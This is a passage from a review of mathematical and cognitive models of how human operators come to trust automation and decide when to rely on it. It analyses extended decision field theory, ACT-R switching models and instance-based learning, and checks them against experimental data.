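### What is left without the threshold

EDFT has more parts than simple trust updating, but the two have the same core. Suppose that performance is visible in both modes, b1 is 1 and there is no noise. Belief is then equal to the last capability, and the trust equation becomes:

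T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × C_A(n−1)

Rearranging the terms gives:

T(n) = T(n−1) + s × [C_A(n−1) − T(n−1)]

This is simple trust updating, where s is the learning rate and capability is the observed performance. Self-confidence follows the same rule with C_M. If the threshold is also zero, the operator uses automation whenever trust is higher than self-confidence, and EDFT reduces to two delta rules and a comparison. Gao and Lee derive the special case b1 = 1 and note that the underlying preference equation is a simple form of delta learning.

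We can therefore put the parts back one at a time. The table shows at which step the operator in the example stops using the faulty automation.

| | No threshold | Threshold of 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| b1 = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| b1 = 2 | 2 | 5 |

A late switch can come from slow learning as well as from a threshold. A single delta rule with a learning rate of 0.12 and no threshold would also produce a switch at step 5. The two accounts predict different recoveries after the repair. The slow learner's trust has only just dropped below self-confidence, to 0.67, and if the repaired machine is visible, it rises above 0.7 one step later. The EDFT operator takes seven steps. To distinguish a threshold from slow learning, an experimenter would need to follow people through both the fault and the recovery, and measure the gap between trust and self-confidence at each switch.

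When b1 is above 1, two delta rules operate in series, with belief following performance and trust following belief. In simple updating with a rate of 0.5, the latest three episodes have weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125, from newest to oldest. With s at 0.5 and b1 at 2, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.19, so the newest episode has the same weight as the one before it.

When the display is poor, this second stage also predicts that trust will keep falling for a short time after the machine recovers. For example, with b1 = 10, a fault that lowers capability from 1.0 to 0.3 for one step reduces trust to 0.965. Trust then falls to 0.951 and 0.947, although the machine is working perfectly again, before it starts to rise. A single delta rule can't produce this delay, because it raises trust as soon as the machine does better than the operator expects. The effect is small, and ratings collected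 once per trial could easily miss it.

A delta rule needs an observation at every step, so when performance is hidden, its only natural course is to leave trust unchanged. EDFT with a very large b0 does nearly the same, except that trust finishes catching up with belief. The feedback loop therefore does not depend on the drift back to the first impression. Two delta rules, each updated only when the operator could see the relevant performance, would also leave some operators stuck in manual control after a repair.

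### What the extension left out

EDFT replaces the shifting attention of the 1993 theory with the noise term. Gao and Lee mention that an operator's attention to the automation may vary, but noise with a mean of zero can only make preference vary randomly around the difference in beliefs. It cannot represent an operator who comes to prefer manual control because they keep thinking about one alarming failure.

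Gao and Lee also dropped the payoffs, which had set the direction and size of each change in preference. They could not easily define payoffs for running the plant, so they chose the size of the noise by searching for values that fitted the data. Capability alone now determines the direction of each change. In the model, an operator prefers automation equally strongly whether its failure would spoil a litre of juice or wreck the plant, unless the modeller raises the threshold to represent the greater risk.

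EDFT also gives no response times, so researchers cannot test it against timing data, a test that Busemeyer and Diederich proposed for the 1993 theory. Preference carries over from one step to the next instead of restarting for each choice, and the model omits the time unit, h. In the example, the five steps before the operator switches represent the time that beliefs and trust take to change after a fault, not how long the operator hesitates at the switch.

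Gao and Lee's model omits time pressure as well as response time. They had no time limit to model, and replaced the rule that lowers the threshold for hurried choices with the constant 1.9. This omission could matter a great deal for a driver. Ding, Hu and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust* that models of how trust develops ignore the limited time drivers have to decide. Such models cannot give the probability that a driver will decide to take over in time.

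Treating capability as an input limits EDFT in two further ways. First, Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, describe EDFT as very general but observe that it contains no knowledge of any task, so it cannot predict how well a person will perform. They therefore carried its basic assumptions over to ACT-R. Second, manual capability in EDFT does not depend on practice. If an operator leaves the automation on for a long time, their estimate of their manual capability may become less accurate, but the capability itself does not change. By contrast, *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who delegate tasks to AI, in which skill improves with use and decays when the person delegates. Short-run performance then determines how much the person delegates next.

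## Testing the 2006 model: which of its parts explained the data

Gao and Lee tested EDFT by simulating a 2002 experiment by Katrina See, Lee's co-author on *Trust in automation*. See studied whether sound helps people run a semi-automatic plant. Her participants encountered faults in both automatic and manual control, so the data suit a model that compares trust with self-confidence.

### See's experiment

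See's 24 participants ran Pasteurizer II, a later version of the simulated juice plant in Lee and Moray's experiments. The settings to control were the feedstock pump, the steam pump and the heater. Half the participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and the other half heard unrelated noise. Each trial lasted four minutes and began in automatic mode, but participants could change mode at any time.

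The first day consisted of training and six trials without faults. The second and third days each had six trials without faults and then ten with faults, which grew larger as the trials went on. Some participants had faults in automatic control on the second day and in manual control on the third, and the others had the opposite order. Combining the two kinds of sound with the two orders gave four groups of six people.

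Gao and Lee modelled 28 of the 38 trials, starting with the fifth trial of the second day. For each trial, they counted how many people had used the automation for all four minutes, part of that time, or none of it. Hardly anyone used it for only part of a trial. As faults in the automation grew, more people switched to working entirely by hand.

### How well the model fitted

Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators. They gave the model the timing and size of the faults and specified when operators could see how well each mode worked, but gave it no information about what See's participants had done. Prediction was easier with Lee and Moray's 1994 equation, which used each operator's actual behaviour on one trial to predict their behaviour on the next.

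| Group | Variance in use explained | Correlation for trust | Correlation for self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, automation faults first | 74% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Sound, automation faults first | 77% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Noise, manual faults first | 77% | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Sound, manual faults first | 79% | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The correlations compare simulated trust and self-confidence with participants' ratings. Gao and Lee attribute most of the discrepancy behind the 0.47 correlation to one participant, whose self-confidence fell sharply when the faults began. In a group of six, one person can easily have that effect. A correlation also measures only whether two sets of values rise and fall together, so it would not reveal simulated trust that was always too high.

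The ratings provide some support for EDFT's assumption that people learn about a mode by using it. In the group that had sound and faced manual faults first, self-confidence fell only slightly when manual control had faults, but rose much more when faults in the automation led people to work by hand. The model reproduced this pattern because its simulated operators learned how good manual control was only when they used it.

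Gao and Lee also reproduced the S-shaped relation between preference and use that earlier studies had found. The curve for their simulated operators is:

use = 100/[1 + e^(−5.13(x + 0.09))]

Here x is trust minus self-confidence, and use is the probability of automatic control, as a percentage. The formula gives 25% when x is −0.3, 61% when x is 0 and 88% when x is 0.3. Use is above 50% when x is 0 because the simulated operators had a bias towards automation.

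The curve accounts for 97% of the variance in the simulation's results, but this figure does not measure how well the simulation fits people. The S shape is also weak evidence for EDFT in particular. Use cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so almost any model in which use rises steeply with preference will produce a similar curve.

### Changing one parameter at a time

Gao and Lee changed one parameter at a time, leaving the others at their fitted values, to show what each did. They started with the group with sound and manual faults, for which the full model explained 79% of the variance.

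| Change to the model | Effect on simulated operators | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 79% |
| Threshold θ = 0 | Switch whenever preference changes sign | 6% |
| Threshold θ = 0.7 | Keep their initial mode | 4% |
| s = 0 | Trust and self-confidence ignore performance | 38% |
| s = 1 | Trust and self-confidence follow belief at once | 77% |
| b1 = 1 | Belief matches the latest visible performance | 80% |
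| b1 = 100 | Belief barely follows performance | 35% |
| σ² = 0 | No random fluctuation | 48% |
| σ² = 1 | Large random fluctuation | 65% |
| z = −0.8 | Strong initial bias towards manual control | 75% |
| z = 0 | No initial bias | 77% |
| z = 0.8 | Strong initial bias towards automation | 29% |

Gao and Lee used these runs to illustrate the parameters, but their figures also suggest that the threshold was essential to the fit and that inertia of trust added little. They did not draw this conclusion.

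The two runs without part of the inertia are almost the same model. With b1 at 1, trust in the visible automation follows simple trust updating with a learning rate of 0.5. With s at 1, trust copies belief, which also updates at a rate of 0.5 because b1 is still 2. Simple updating with a threshold therefore explained 77% of the variance in one run and 80% in the other, compared with 79% for the full model. These small differences mean little with only six people in the group. If half of all operators would choose automation on a given trial, the standard error for a sample of six is about 20 percentage points.

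Gao and Lee set b1 to 2, although 1 fit slightly better, because the plant's display was not perfectly transparent. They reported no run with both s and b1 at 1, which would have removed all the inertia of trust, so it is unclear whether the model needs any lag in trust to fit the data. The data do rule out trust that hardly changes, since the fit fell to 35% with very slow learning and to 38% with no learning.

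The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a short lag, because a step in the model is shorter than a trial and faults grew gradually over ten trials. In the earlier example of a sudden fault, removing one of the two lags made the operator switch at step 3 instead of step 5. If a four-minute trial contained 20 steps, this two-step difference would be 24 seconds, a tenth of the trial.

Slow learning may have mattered more for people who heard noise. In See's data, trust and reliance had less inertia after automation faults when the sound was informative. In the model, a smaller b1 for the groups that heard informative sound produces this difference. But Gao and Lee chose both values of b1 partly to fit the same data, and their illustration covers only one of those groups.

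### Why the model needed a threshold

Removing the threshold damaged the fit so badly because simulated operators then switched back and forth within each trial. Suppose preference fluctuates around an average of 0.1 in favour of automation. With s at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for the noise in trust and in self-confidence, preference is below zero on about 27% of steps, scattered through the trial, and an operator without a threshold would work by hand on all of them. With a threshold of 0.27, the operator leaves automatic control only when preference is below −0.27, which happens on about 1% of steps.

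These figures again treat the printed 0.1 as a standard deviation. The very high threshold in the parameter runs also supports that reading. Gao and Lee calculated it as 5 times √(2σ²) and printed 0.7, which fits a standard deviation of 0.1, whereas a variance of 0.1 would give 2.24. If the 0.2 for the noise groups is also a standard deviation, the fitted threshold for those groups would be 0.54, twice that of the sound groups.

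The model needs a threshold partly because it uses noise to represent differences between people. All the simulated operators in a condition have the same parameters and see the same faults. Without noise they would all make the same choices, so the model could not show some people using automation while others worked by hand. This helps explain why the fit fell to 48% when Gao and Lee removed the noise. But noise at every step would also make each operator switch back and forth repeatedly, so the threshold has to prevent most of the switches.

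Real operators may differ in more lasting ways, such as how much confidence they start with in manual control or how quickly they learn. A model with such differences and little noise could produce all-or-nothing use with a much smaller threshold, or none. A model in which people compare trust with self-confidence once, at the start of each trial, and then keep to their choice could do the same. Gao and Lee tested neither model. Their result shows that EDFT needs something to stop its operators from switching constantly, but it does not establish that people have a threshold like the model's.

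The threshold also doesn't fully explain inertia across trials in this experiment. Every trial began in automatic mode and stayed there unless the participant changed it, so someone who wanted to work by hand for several trials had to turn the automation off each time.

### First impressions and the feedback loop

The results for starting bias illustrate the feedback loop. A strong bias towards manual control had little effect on the fit, because operators could see the automation's performance and correct a low opinion of it. A strong bias towards automation, however, reduced the fit to 29%. In that run, operators began with a belief of 0.2 about manual control and could improve it only by working manually, which their low opinion discouraged.

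By contrast, b0, which sets how fast belief returns to the first impression when performance is hidden, made almost no difference. Gao and Lee compared their value of 50 with 1 and with 10 billion. Using 50 improved the fit by 5% for one group and not at all for the other three. They acknowledge that setting b0 to 1 would greatly simplify the model, but they kept the parameter because they expected it to matter more where operators can judge each kind of control, automatic or manual, only by using it.

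The 2006 paper does not report a simulation in which operators can always see how well manual control would work. Such a run would have removed the feedback loop. Without it, we cannot tell from the fit how much of See's data depended on the loop, although the changes in self-confidence suggest that the loop had some effect.

### Visible and hidden automation

Gao and Lee used another simulation to compare automation whose performance was always visible with automation that operators could judge only by using it. The automation was better than manual control except during faults, when it was worse. Manual performance was constant and always visible. The parameters were the same as for the sound groups, except that b1 was 1.

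Both groups of operators behaved the same way until the automation recovered. After that, operators who could see its performance learned of the recovery sooner and were more likely to use it again, while the others tended to stay with manual control even though the automation was now better.

Gao and Lee hoped to explain conflicting human results from three studies in this way. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust failed to recover fully after a pump's automation improved. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh and a 1994 thesis by Victor Riley, participants used automation again without delay after it recovered. Gao and Lee matched the first result to hidden automation and the other two to visible automation.

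The explanation is plausible, but the simulation cannot confirm it. The studies used different tasks, and the comparison is between a result about trust and results about use. An operator may use a machine again before fully trusting it. It is also uncertain how to classify the plants, because the classification depends on the procedure as well as the machine. The automation in See's plant counted as visible only because each trial began with it running. A direct test would use the same task and faults for everyone, and vary only whether people could see the automation's performance while working by hand.

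### How strong the evidence is

Gao and Lee chose several parameter values by searching for a good fit to See's data, then reported the fit to the same data without reserving any trials or participants to test predictions. The search was informal, so better values might exist. However, a model's fit to the data used to choose its parameters usually overstates how well it would predict new behaviour.

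Gao and Lee also set the capabilities of automatic and manual control directly from the fault schedule. Any model in which people avoid a faulty mode would reproduce part of the pattern given the same information. Gao and Lee did not fit simpler models to the same trials, which they would have needed to do to find out how much EDFT adds. They compared EDFT with other models only in words. One of these was Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky's neural-network model of how people stop checking reliable automation, known as complacency, and how they recover from it. Gao and Lee objected that neural networks relate inputs to outputs without describing the mental process between them. This objection is a reason to prefer EDFT as an explanation, but it doesn't show which model predicts behaviour better.

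Gao and Lee anticipated some of these criticisms. They accepted that a good fit is not enough evidence, because it does not show how many other patterns the model could have fitted or how variable the data are. They called for tests on a large body of data from different tasks. They defended the number of parameters by arguing that each describes a specific mental process, that four came from decision field theory, and that only five are free.

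Five parameters are few for a model that produces trust and self-confidence as well as use, and Gao and Lee took the value of s from the 1992 experiment rather than adjusting it to See's data. But the parameter runs weaken the argument that each parameter describes a necessary process. Of the two parameters that Gao and Lee added to decision field theory, b0 had almost no effect, and setting b1 to the value that removes it did not harm the fit in the group they illustrated.

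Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, repeat two of the limits that Gao and Lee acknowledged: the modeller must know the capabilities in advance, and the model needs testing on a wider range of data. They are more optimistic about applying the model to other tasks, because it depends on general beliefs and can update them as new information arrives. They also credit it with accounting for risk through the utilities of payoffs. Decision field theory does this, but EDFT replaced those payoffs with beliefs about capability.

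### Later uses and related models

Peter-Paul van Maanen and Kees van Dongen had proposed a similar model in 2005. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe it in their review, a person and a machine divide a task, and the person's preference depends on the difference between self-trust and trust in the machine. Van Maanen and van Dongen designed an experiment in which the person and the machine would predict which of three places a disturbance would appear in. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues criticise the design for not specifying the rewards or penalties for right and wrong allocations.

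Gao and Lee suggested extending EDFT to several operators and several automatic systems, to study how sharing information about the automation affects trust. In the model's terms, an operator working by hand could learn from a colleague that a machine had recovered, and could then return to it when they otherwise never would. The 2006 paper did not test this proposal against human data.

*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, by Fei Gao, Clare and colleagues, models people controlling several robots. (Fei Gao is not the Ji Gao of the 2006 paper.) It uses a different method, system dynamics, which represents quantities that affect one another over time. The paper analysed a simulated search-and-rescue experiment in which operators took manual control when they lost trust in the automatic planner directing the robots. Operators who rarely took control performed worst, while those who took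 it most often reported a higher workload and performed no better than moderate users. This suggests that manual control becomes harder as the operator uses it more, an effect that EDFT does not include.

The name "extended decision field theory" can also refer to a different model. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) uses it for a 2009 extension by a different Lee, as part of a simulation of human decisions. That version allows any number of options and updates their values and the attention given to each attribute as the environment changes. It keeps the shifting attention that Gao and Lee replaced with noise, so its applications are not evidence about the 2006 model.

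Much of the later literature cites EDFT without retesting it. For example, *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) cites the pasteurisation result as evidence that reliance depends on both trust and self-confidence. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) list EDFT as one of only a few computational models of trust. They warn that mathematical models of this general kind are easier to build than cognitive architectures but may transfer poorly to other tasks.

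Jeevanandam and Jain fit a related model to human data in 2025, but they did not test EDFT itself. Sixteen people drove a simulator through a city with construction zones. They could turn the automation on or off once it became available. It never made an error, but the drivers did not know this. The simulation paused at intersections while they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload. In the model, a driver uses the automation if trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or workload is high enough. Each driver has 12 parameters, including their own thresholds.

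The model gave the correct mode more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. For three of those 13, it predicted no change of mode. One of the three still scored 90%, so a score can be high simply because the driver seldom switches. In a stricter test on the seven drivers whom the model had fitted well, Jeevanandam and Jain estimated the parameters from the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy was above 80% for four drivers but only 67%, 41% and 36% for the other three. For one driver, the model predicted all three times the driver chose to take over in the second half.

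These results also suggest two additions to EDFT. Among the drivers whose ratings the model fitted well, trust tended to fall in construction zones, although the automation worked perfectly throughout. In EDFT, trust would fall there only through noise, because the automation's capability was constant. For three drivers, perceived risk was the only rating that changed the predicted mode. The evidence for adding risk is tentative, because the model predicted the correct mode only 59% of the time for one of these drivers and did badly on the second half of another's drive.

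## ACT-R models that learn when to switch modes, up to 2020

EDFT cannot perform a task, so Morita and colleagues rebuilt its comparison of trust with self-confidence in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture. ACT-R is a program with fixed mechanisms for perception, memory, choice and movement, to which researchers add the knowledge that a particular task requires. Morita and colleagues wanted the simulation to produce manual performance from how quickly a person can look, decide and press a key.

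### How ACT-R works

In *ACT-R*, Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) trace the Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational (ACT-R) architecture back to a 1973 simulation of human memory. One of their examples is Dario Salvucci's driving model. Salvucci gave ACT-R knowledge about cars, lanes and turns, and connected its simulated eyes and hands to a car simulator. With added knowledge of how to dial a telephone, the same model could predict how dialling affects driving.

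*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) described ACT-R as a set of modules that work at the same time. A visual module finds and identifies objects, a manual module controls the hands, a declarative module retrieves facts from memory, and a goal module keeps track of the current task. The modules pass information to the rest of the system through buffers, which each hold one item.

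ACT-R represents knowledge of how to do something as production rules, which are if-then instructions such as "if the car is to the left of the lane, steer right". A rule can fire, or take effect, when its condition matches the contents of the buffers. Only one rule fires at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds, so a simulated person can apply at most about 20 rules a second. Key presses and shifts of attention take extra time.

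Anderson and colleagues illustrate these timings with an experiment in which people named the pitch of a tone aloud and pressed a key to show the position of an object. The two tasks took 445 and 279 milliseconds on average when done separately, and 456 and 283 milliseconds when done together. An ACT-R model of the experiment also did both tasks with almost no delay, because hearing the tone took longer than seeing the object, so the tasks needed a rule at different moments.

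Unlike EDFT, whose steps have no stated length, ACT-R has fixed timings. A modeller can use them to work out how many times a person could have learned from experience in 40 seconds, and how much longer steering by hand takes than watching a machine steer.

### Utility learning and rule choice

Often several rules match the buffers at once. ACT-R then chooses between them by their utility, a number that represents how much reward has followed each rule in the past. After a reward, the utility of rule i changes as follows:

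Uᵢ(n) = Uᵢ(n−1) + α[Rᵢ(n) − Uᵢ(n−1)]

Here R is the reward and α is the learning rate. A reward changes the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward. This is the equation for simple trust updating with reward in place of observed performance, so any advantage of an ACT-R model over simple trust updating must come from something other than how it learns.

The probability of choosing rule i from the matching rules is:

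P(i) = e^(Uᵢ/(√2 s)) / Σⱼ e^(Uⱼ/(√2 s))

The sum in the denominator covers all the matching rules, and s sets the amount of random noise in the choice. This s is unrelated to the growth-decay rate in EDFT. If two rules have utilities of 6 and 5, the rule with the higher utility is chosen 67% of the time when s is 1 and 80% of the time when s is 0.5. Its chance of being chosen approaches 100% as s approaches zero.

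Researchers had already used this kind of learning to explain repeated choice. Fu and Anderson's *From recurrent choice to skill learning* proposed a similar mechanism that accounts for the effects of a reward's probability, size, variability and delay. Few researchers had applied it to the use of automation, and Morita and colleagues knew of little such work on tasks where the operator has to act quickly.

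### The line-following experiment

The human data came from experiments in *Experimental Investigation of Calibration and Resolution in Human-Automation System Interaction* (Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues, 2013). Participants had to keep a red circle, the "vehicle", on a black line that scrolled down a screen. They could steer with the left and right arrow keys or let an automatic controller steer, and they pressed the space bar to switch modes. A warning appeared whenever the vehicle was off the line.

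In both modes, some steering commands failed at random, and the experimenters set each mode's success rate to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70%. This gave 25 combinations, and participants steered for 40 seconds in each. Morita and colleagues analysed data from 63 people, after adding participants from a later study to the original 27.

The success rates mattered because they affected whether the vehicle could keep up with the line. The line consisted of short pieces at different angles, with a new piece about every two seconds. On the shallowest pieces, at 30 degrees to the horizontal, the line moved sideways at about 42 pixels a second. A vehicle steered constantly in one direction would cover 48 pixels a second if every command worked, about 34 at a success rate of 70%, and 14 at 30%. Even the best controller in the experiment therefore fell behind on the shallowest pieces, and the worst also fell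 behind on pieces at 45 degrees, where the line moved at 24 pixels a second.

People stayed on the line longer when either success rate was higher. They used automation more when it worked well and less when manual control worked well, and they switched more often when both modes were poor. Maehigashi and colleagues also found that people used automation adequately but responded unequally to changes in automatic and manual performance. This unequal response, like the evidence from Biswas and colleagues, casts some doubt on models that give trust and self-confidence equal weight.

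### A model that steers

Morita and colleagues' model has 11 production rules. In each cycle, one rule finds the vehicle and another finds the next corner of the line. The model then either stays in its current mode or fires a rule that begins a switch. In automatic mode, the rule for staying, KeepA, only clears the goal buffer for the next cycle. Manual mode has four rules for pressing and releasing the arrow keys, and a fifth, KeepM, that leaves the keys as they are.

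A cycle in automatic mode needs three rules, so it takes at least 150 milliseconds. In 40 seconds the model could complete up to about 270 such cycles and learn from a reward in each one. Manual cycles take longer because the simulated hand needs time to prepare and make each movement.

Before letting the model choose a mode, Morita and colleagues checked how well it steered by comparing 1,000 manual runs with the performance of 65 people who had no automation. The model spent slightly less time on the line than people did, with a typical difference of 1.4 percentage points. At the same success rate, such as 50%, both people and the model did worse by hand than the automation did. In EDFT the modeller would have had to enter that difference directly, but in ACT-R it came from the time needed to see and act.

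The simulated task was slightly easier in one respect, because the corners were marked as points for the model, whereas participants saw only the line.

The model went through several versions. In *Modeling human-automation interaction in a unified cognitive architecture* (2011), Morita, Miwa and colleagues already represented reliance by the utilities of rules, but the model reproduced only some qualitative features of the data. Later that year, in *Modeling Decision Making on the Use of Automation*, they added a component that monitored the model's internal state.

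### Rewards for slow and fast modes

In the standard version of the 2020 model, the model receives a reward of 10 when it finds the vehicle on the line and 0 when it finds it off the line. Every utility starts at 5, and the learning rate is 0.2. Good steering raises the utility of staying in the current mode, while poor steering lowers it until the model selects the rule for switching.

Manual rules are at a disadvantage because they fire less often. Suppose that a manual cycle takes 300 milliseconds and an automatic cycle takes 150, and that the vehicle is always on the line. In 0.6 seconds of automatic control, four updates raise the utility of KeepA from 5 to about 8. The same period of manual control allows only two updates, which raise the utility of KeepM from 5 to 6.8. The simulated operator thus becomes less confident in manual control than in automatic control, although both modes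 have worked perfectly.

Morita and colleagues' remedy came from a branch of reinforcement learning that deals with actions of varying length. It adds up the rewards received over the whole interval since the last update:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward for one unit of time, and γ discounts rewards that come later. In the line-following model, the reward is approximately the distance the vehicle has travelled:

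On the line: R = 48 × seconds since the last reward

Off the line: R = distance between the vehicle's last two observed positions

An automatic cycle of 150 milliseconds on the line now receives a reward of 7.2, and a manual cycle of 300 milliseconds receives 14.4. This overcorrects, because utility learning averages the reward per update. With perfect steering, the utility of KeepA would settle at 7.2 and that of KeepM at 14.4, so the slower mode would have the higher utility for the same success. Real manual cycles were only slightly slower than automatic ones, so the bias is smaller than in this example but in the same direction.

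The new reward also carries more information. The standard reward is zero whenever the vehicle is off the line, regardless of its success rate. With the new reward, a vehicle steering steadily back towards the line for 150 milliseconds receives about 5 if 70% of its commands work, but only about 2 if 30% do, so the model gets evidence of a mode's capability even while it is failing to follow the line. Morita and colleagues changed both the period a reward covers and what it measures, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

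Modellers often have this freedom in choosing rewards. *When, What, and How Much to Reward in Reinforcement Learning-Based Models* (2012) reports that these choices, especially when to give rewards, greatly affect learning, and that the literature rarely discusses them.

### A gate between the modes

Standard ACT-R also never compares the two modes directly. In automatic mode, KeepA competes with the rule for switching to manual control, not with KeepM. The switching rule's utility depends on whether the vehicle is on the line just after the switch, and that depends largely on the mode the operator has just left. The model may therefore switch to manual control because automation is performing badly, even if manual control performed worse a few seconds earlier.

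Morita and colleagues describe utility learning as the same as Q-learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning, but the ACT-R equation lacks a term that Q-learning has. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Production-based Cognitive Models*, give the full Q-learning equation, which includes both the reward and the estimated value of the best action available in the next state. With this second term, the rule for switching to manual control would gain value whenever the manual rules had high utilities. Without it, the comparison has to come from another mechanism.

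Morita and colleagues added a gate. They treated the utility of KeepA as trust, T, and the utility of KeepM as self-confidence, SC, and added a condition to each switching rule:

- The model can switch to automatic control only if SC ≤ T.
- It can switch to manual control only if SC ≥ T.

An open gate permits a switch, but the model switches only if the switching rule has a higher utility than the rules that would keep it in its current mode.

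Suppose the model starts in automatic mode with all utilities at 5, and the standard rewards apply. One cycle on the line raises trust to 5 + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 6. Self-confidence is still 5, below trust, so the gate to manual control is closed. One cycle off the line then lowers trust to 6 + 0.2 × (0 − 6) = 4.8, which is below self-confidence, so the gate opens. The switching rule beats KeepA because it has a utility of 5, and the model changes to manual control.

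This model updates trust with a single delta rule and lacks EDFT's separate belief stage. Trust changes only while the automation is in use, and self-confidence changes only during manual control. In EDFT's terms, each mode is hidden when not in use, and the operator's last opinion of it does not fade. If trust is 6 and early bad luck has left self-confidence at 3, the model will not return to manual control until the automation has performed badly enough to lower trust to 3, which takes four consecutive cycles off the line.

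### How the four versions fitted

Morita and colleagues ran four versions of the model 500 times each: standard ACT-R, each remedy by itself, and both together. The table gives R², which measures how well the model's pattern across conditions matches the human pattern, and, in brackets, the root-mean-square error, which is the typical size of the model's errors.

| Version | Share of time on the line | Share of automatic use | Number of switches |
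|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT-R | 0.79 (0.135) | 0.46 (0.213) | 0.43 (14.8) |
| Gate only | 0.91 (0.101) | 0.62 (0.149) | 0.61 (11.1) |
| Summed rewards only | 0.93 (0.107) | 0.79 (0.138) | 0.68 (15.6) |
| Gate and summed rewards | 0.97 (0.053) | 0.95 (0.072) | 0.80 (6.0) |

The combined version was best on every measure, with a typical error in automation use of about seven percentage points. The change to the rewards made the biggest improvement to the pattern of automation use. Without that change, the success rate of manual control had no effect on how much the model used automation, whereas people clearly took it into account.

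Using summed rewards alone raised R² for the number of switches from 0.43 to 0.68, but slightly increased the typical error, to nearly 16 switches in a 40-second run. That version was better at predicting which conditions would produce more switching, but no better at predicting how many switches people would make. Even the combined version switched more often than people did.

In one respect, this evidence is stronger than Gao and Lee's, because Morita and colleagues kept ACT-R's default learning rate and set the noise to zero instead of searching for values that matched the data. Simulated operators still differed because the course varied and different commands happened to fail.

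But Morita and colleagues chose the remedies and tested them on the same data that the standard version had failed to fit. The human results also varied smoothly with the two success rates, so a high R² may be fairly easy to achieve. Morita and colleagues did not fit EDFT or a pair of delta rules to the 25 conditions, so it is hard to say how much of the fit depends on the simulated eyes and hands.

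### Why the model switches too often

Morita and colleagues suggest that emotional reactions, such as disappointment when the result is much worse than expected, might improve the predicted number of switches. A simpler possible explanation for the mismatch, which they did not test, is that the gate has no equivalent of EDFT's switching threshold, so it opens as soon as self-confidence equals trust, even if the difference that follows is small.

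The earlier example shows how this could produce too many switches. Suppose the vehicle stays off the line after the first switch and the only choice in manual mode is between KeepM and the rule for switching back.

| Complete cycle off the line | Mode | Trust | Self-confidence | Utility of switching | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic | 4.80 | 5.00 | 5.00 | Manual |
| 2 | Manual | 4.80 | 4.00 | 5.00 | Automatic |
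| 3 | Automatic | 3.84 | 4.00 | 4.00 | Manual |
| 4 | Manual | 3.84 | 3.20 | 4.00 | Automatic |

While the vehicle is off the line, the model uses each mode for one full cycle and then switches to the other, because each failure leaves the current mode ranked just below the alternative. This alternation would also explain why the model, like people, switches most when both modes are poor.

A margin would slow the switching. If the model could switch only when the other mode was ahead by at least one point, it would take two cycles off the line to leave automatic control and three more to leave manual control. Slower learning would delay the first switch but not the second. With a learning rate of 0.05 and no margin, trust would take four cycles to fall from 6 to below 5, but the model would then give up manual control after a single bad cycle because trust and self-confidence would be almost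 equal. The number of switches could therefore help to distinguish a margin from slow learning in a task like this one, where both modes keep failing.

There are other possible explanations besides the missing threshold. The model can choose its mode up to six or seven times a second, and people may choose much less often. People might also find switching annoying or tiring, while the only direct penalty in the model is the time it takes. Morita and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could add a margin to the gate, or make the model choose less often, and compare the results with the same human data.

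The experiment provides little evidence about how people recover from a fault, because the success rates stayed constant throughout each 40-second run. A model could fit the average share of automatic use very well and still be wrong about how long someone avoids a machine after it is repaired.

The model also does not recall particular episodes. It stores past rewards only as part of a rule's utility, so a failure on a steep bend affects later choices on a straight stretch just as much as on another bend. Morita and colleagues considered instance-based learning, which does recall past episodes, but rejected it for this task because retrieving a memory takes too long when the operator must act several times a second. This objection is much weaker for a plant where each trial lasts several minutes.

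## Instance-based learning: relying on automation by recalling past episodes, 2003 to 2020

Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003), in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*, proposed instance-based learning theory to explain how people learn from memory when earlier decisions affect later ones. According to the theory, people store each decision as an instance, which records the situation, the action they took and how well it turned out. In a new situation, they recall instances from similar situations and choose the action with the best remembered results.

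An instance-based model, unlike simple trust updating, stores past episodes and computes an expectation from them at the moment of choice. The expectation can therefore differ between situations, and it can also change while the operator is not using the machine.

### The water purification plant

Gonzalez and colleagues tested the theory with a computer game in which a player runs a water purification plant by hand. The game has no automation, so its results bear on how people learn from episodes in general. *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (Gonzalez and Quesada, 2003) describes a plant with 22 tanks, each with two pumps. Water arrives at times the player can't predict and has to pass through a chain of tanks before a deadline. Only five pumps can run at once, and after a pump stops, it needs ten simulated minutes of cleaning before the player can start it or another in its place. The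 designers modelled the game on mail sorting in the United States Postal Service, with water standing for mail and tanks for sorting machines.

According to the theory, people remember a situation, the decision they made in it and the value of that decision. In one player's first instance, at 2:06 in the simulated afternoon, tank 1 held 27 gallons that were due out by 8 o'clock, and the player opened a pump. The value of the decision was the time left before the deadline, 354 minutes.

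Gonzalez and Quesada had 64 students play 18 games each over three days. They compared each decision with the corresponding one in the previous game, by its timing and the amount of water in the tank. Decisions became more alike with practice, and students whose decisions were more alike also processed more water on time. But similarity explained only 18.5% of the differences in performance. The link could also have arisen without recall of particular episodes, because players who found a workable routine and stuck to it would have made similar decisions and scored well.

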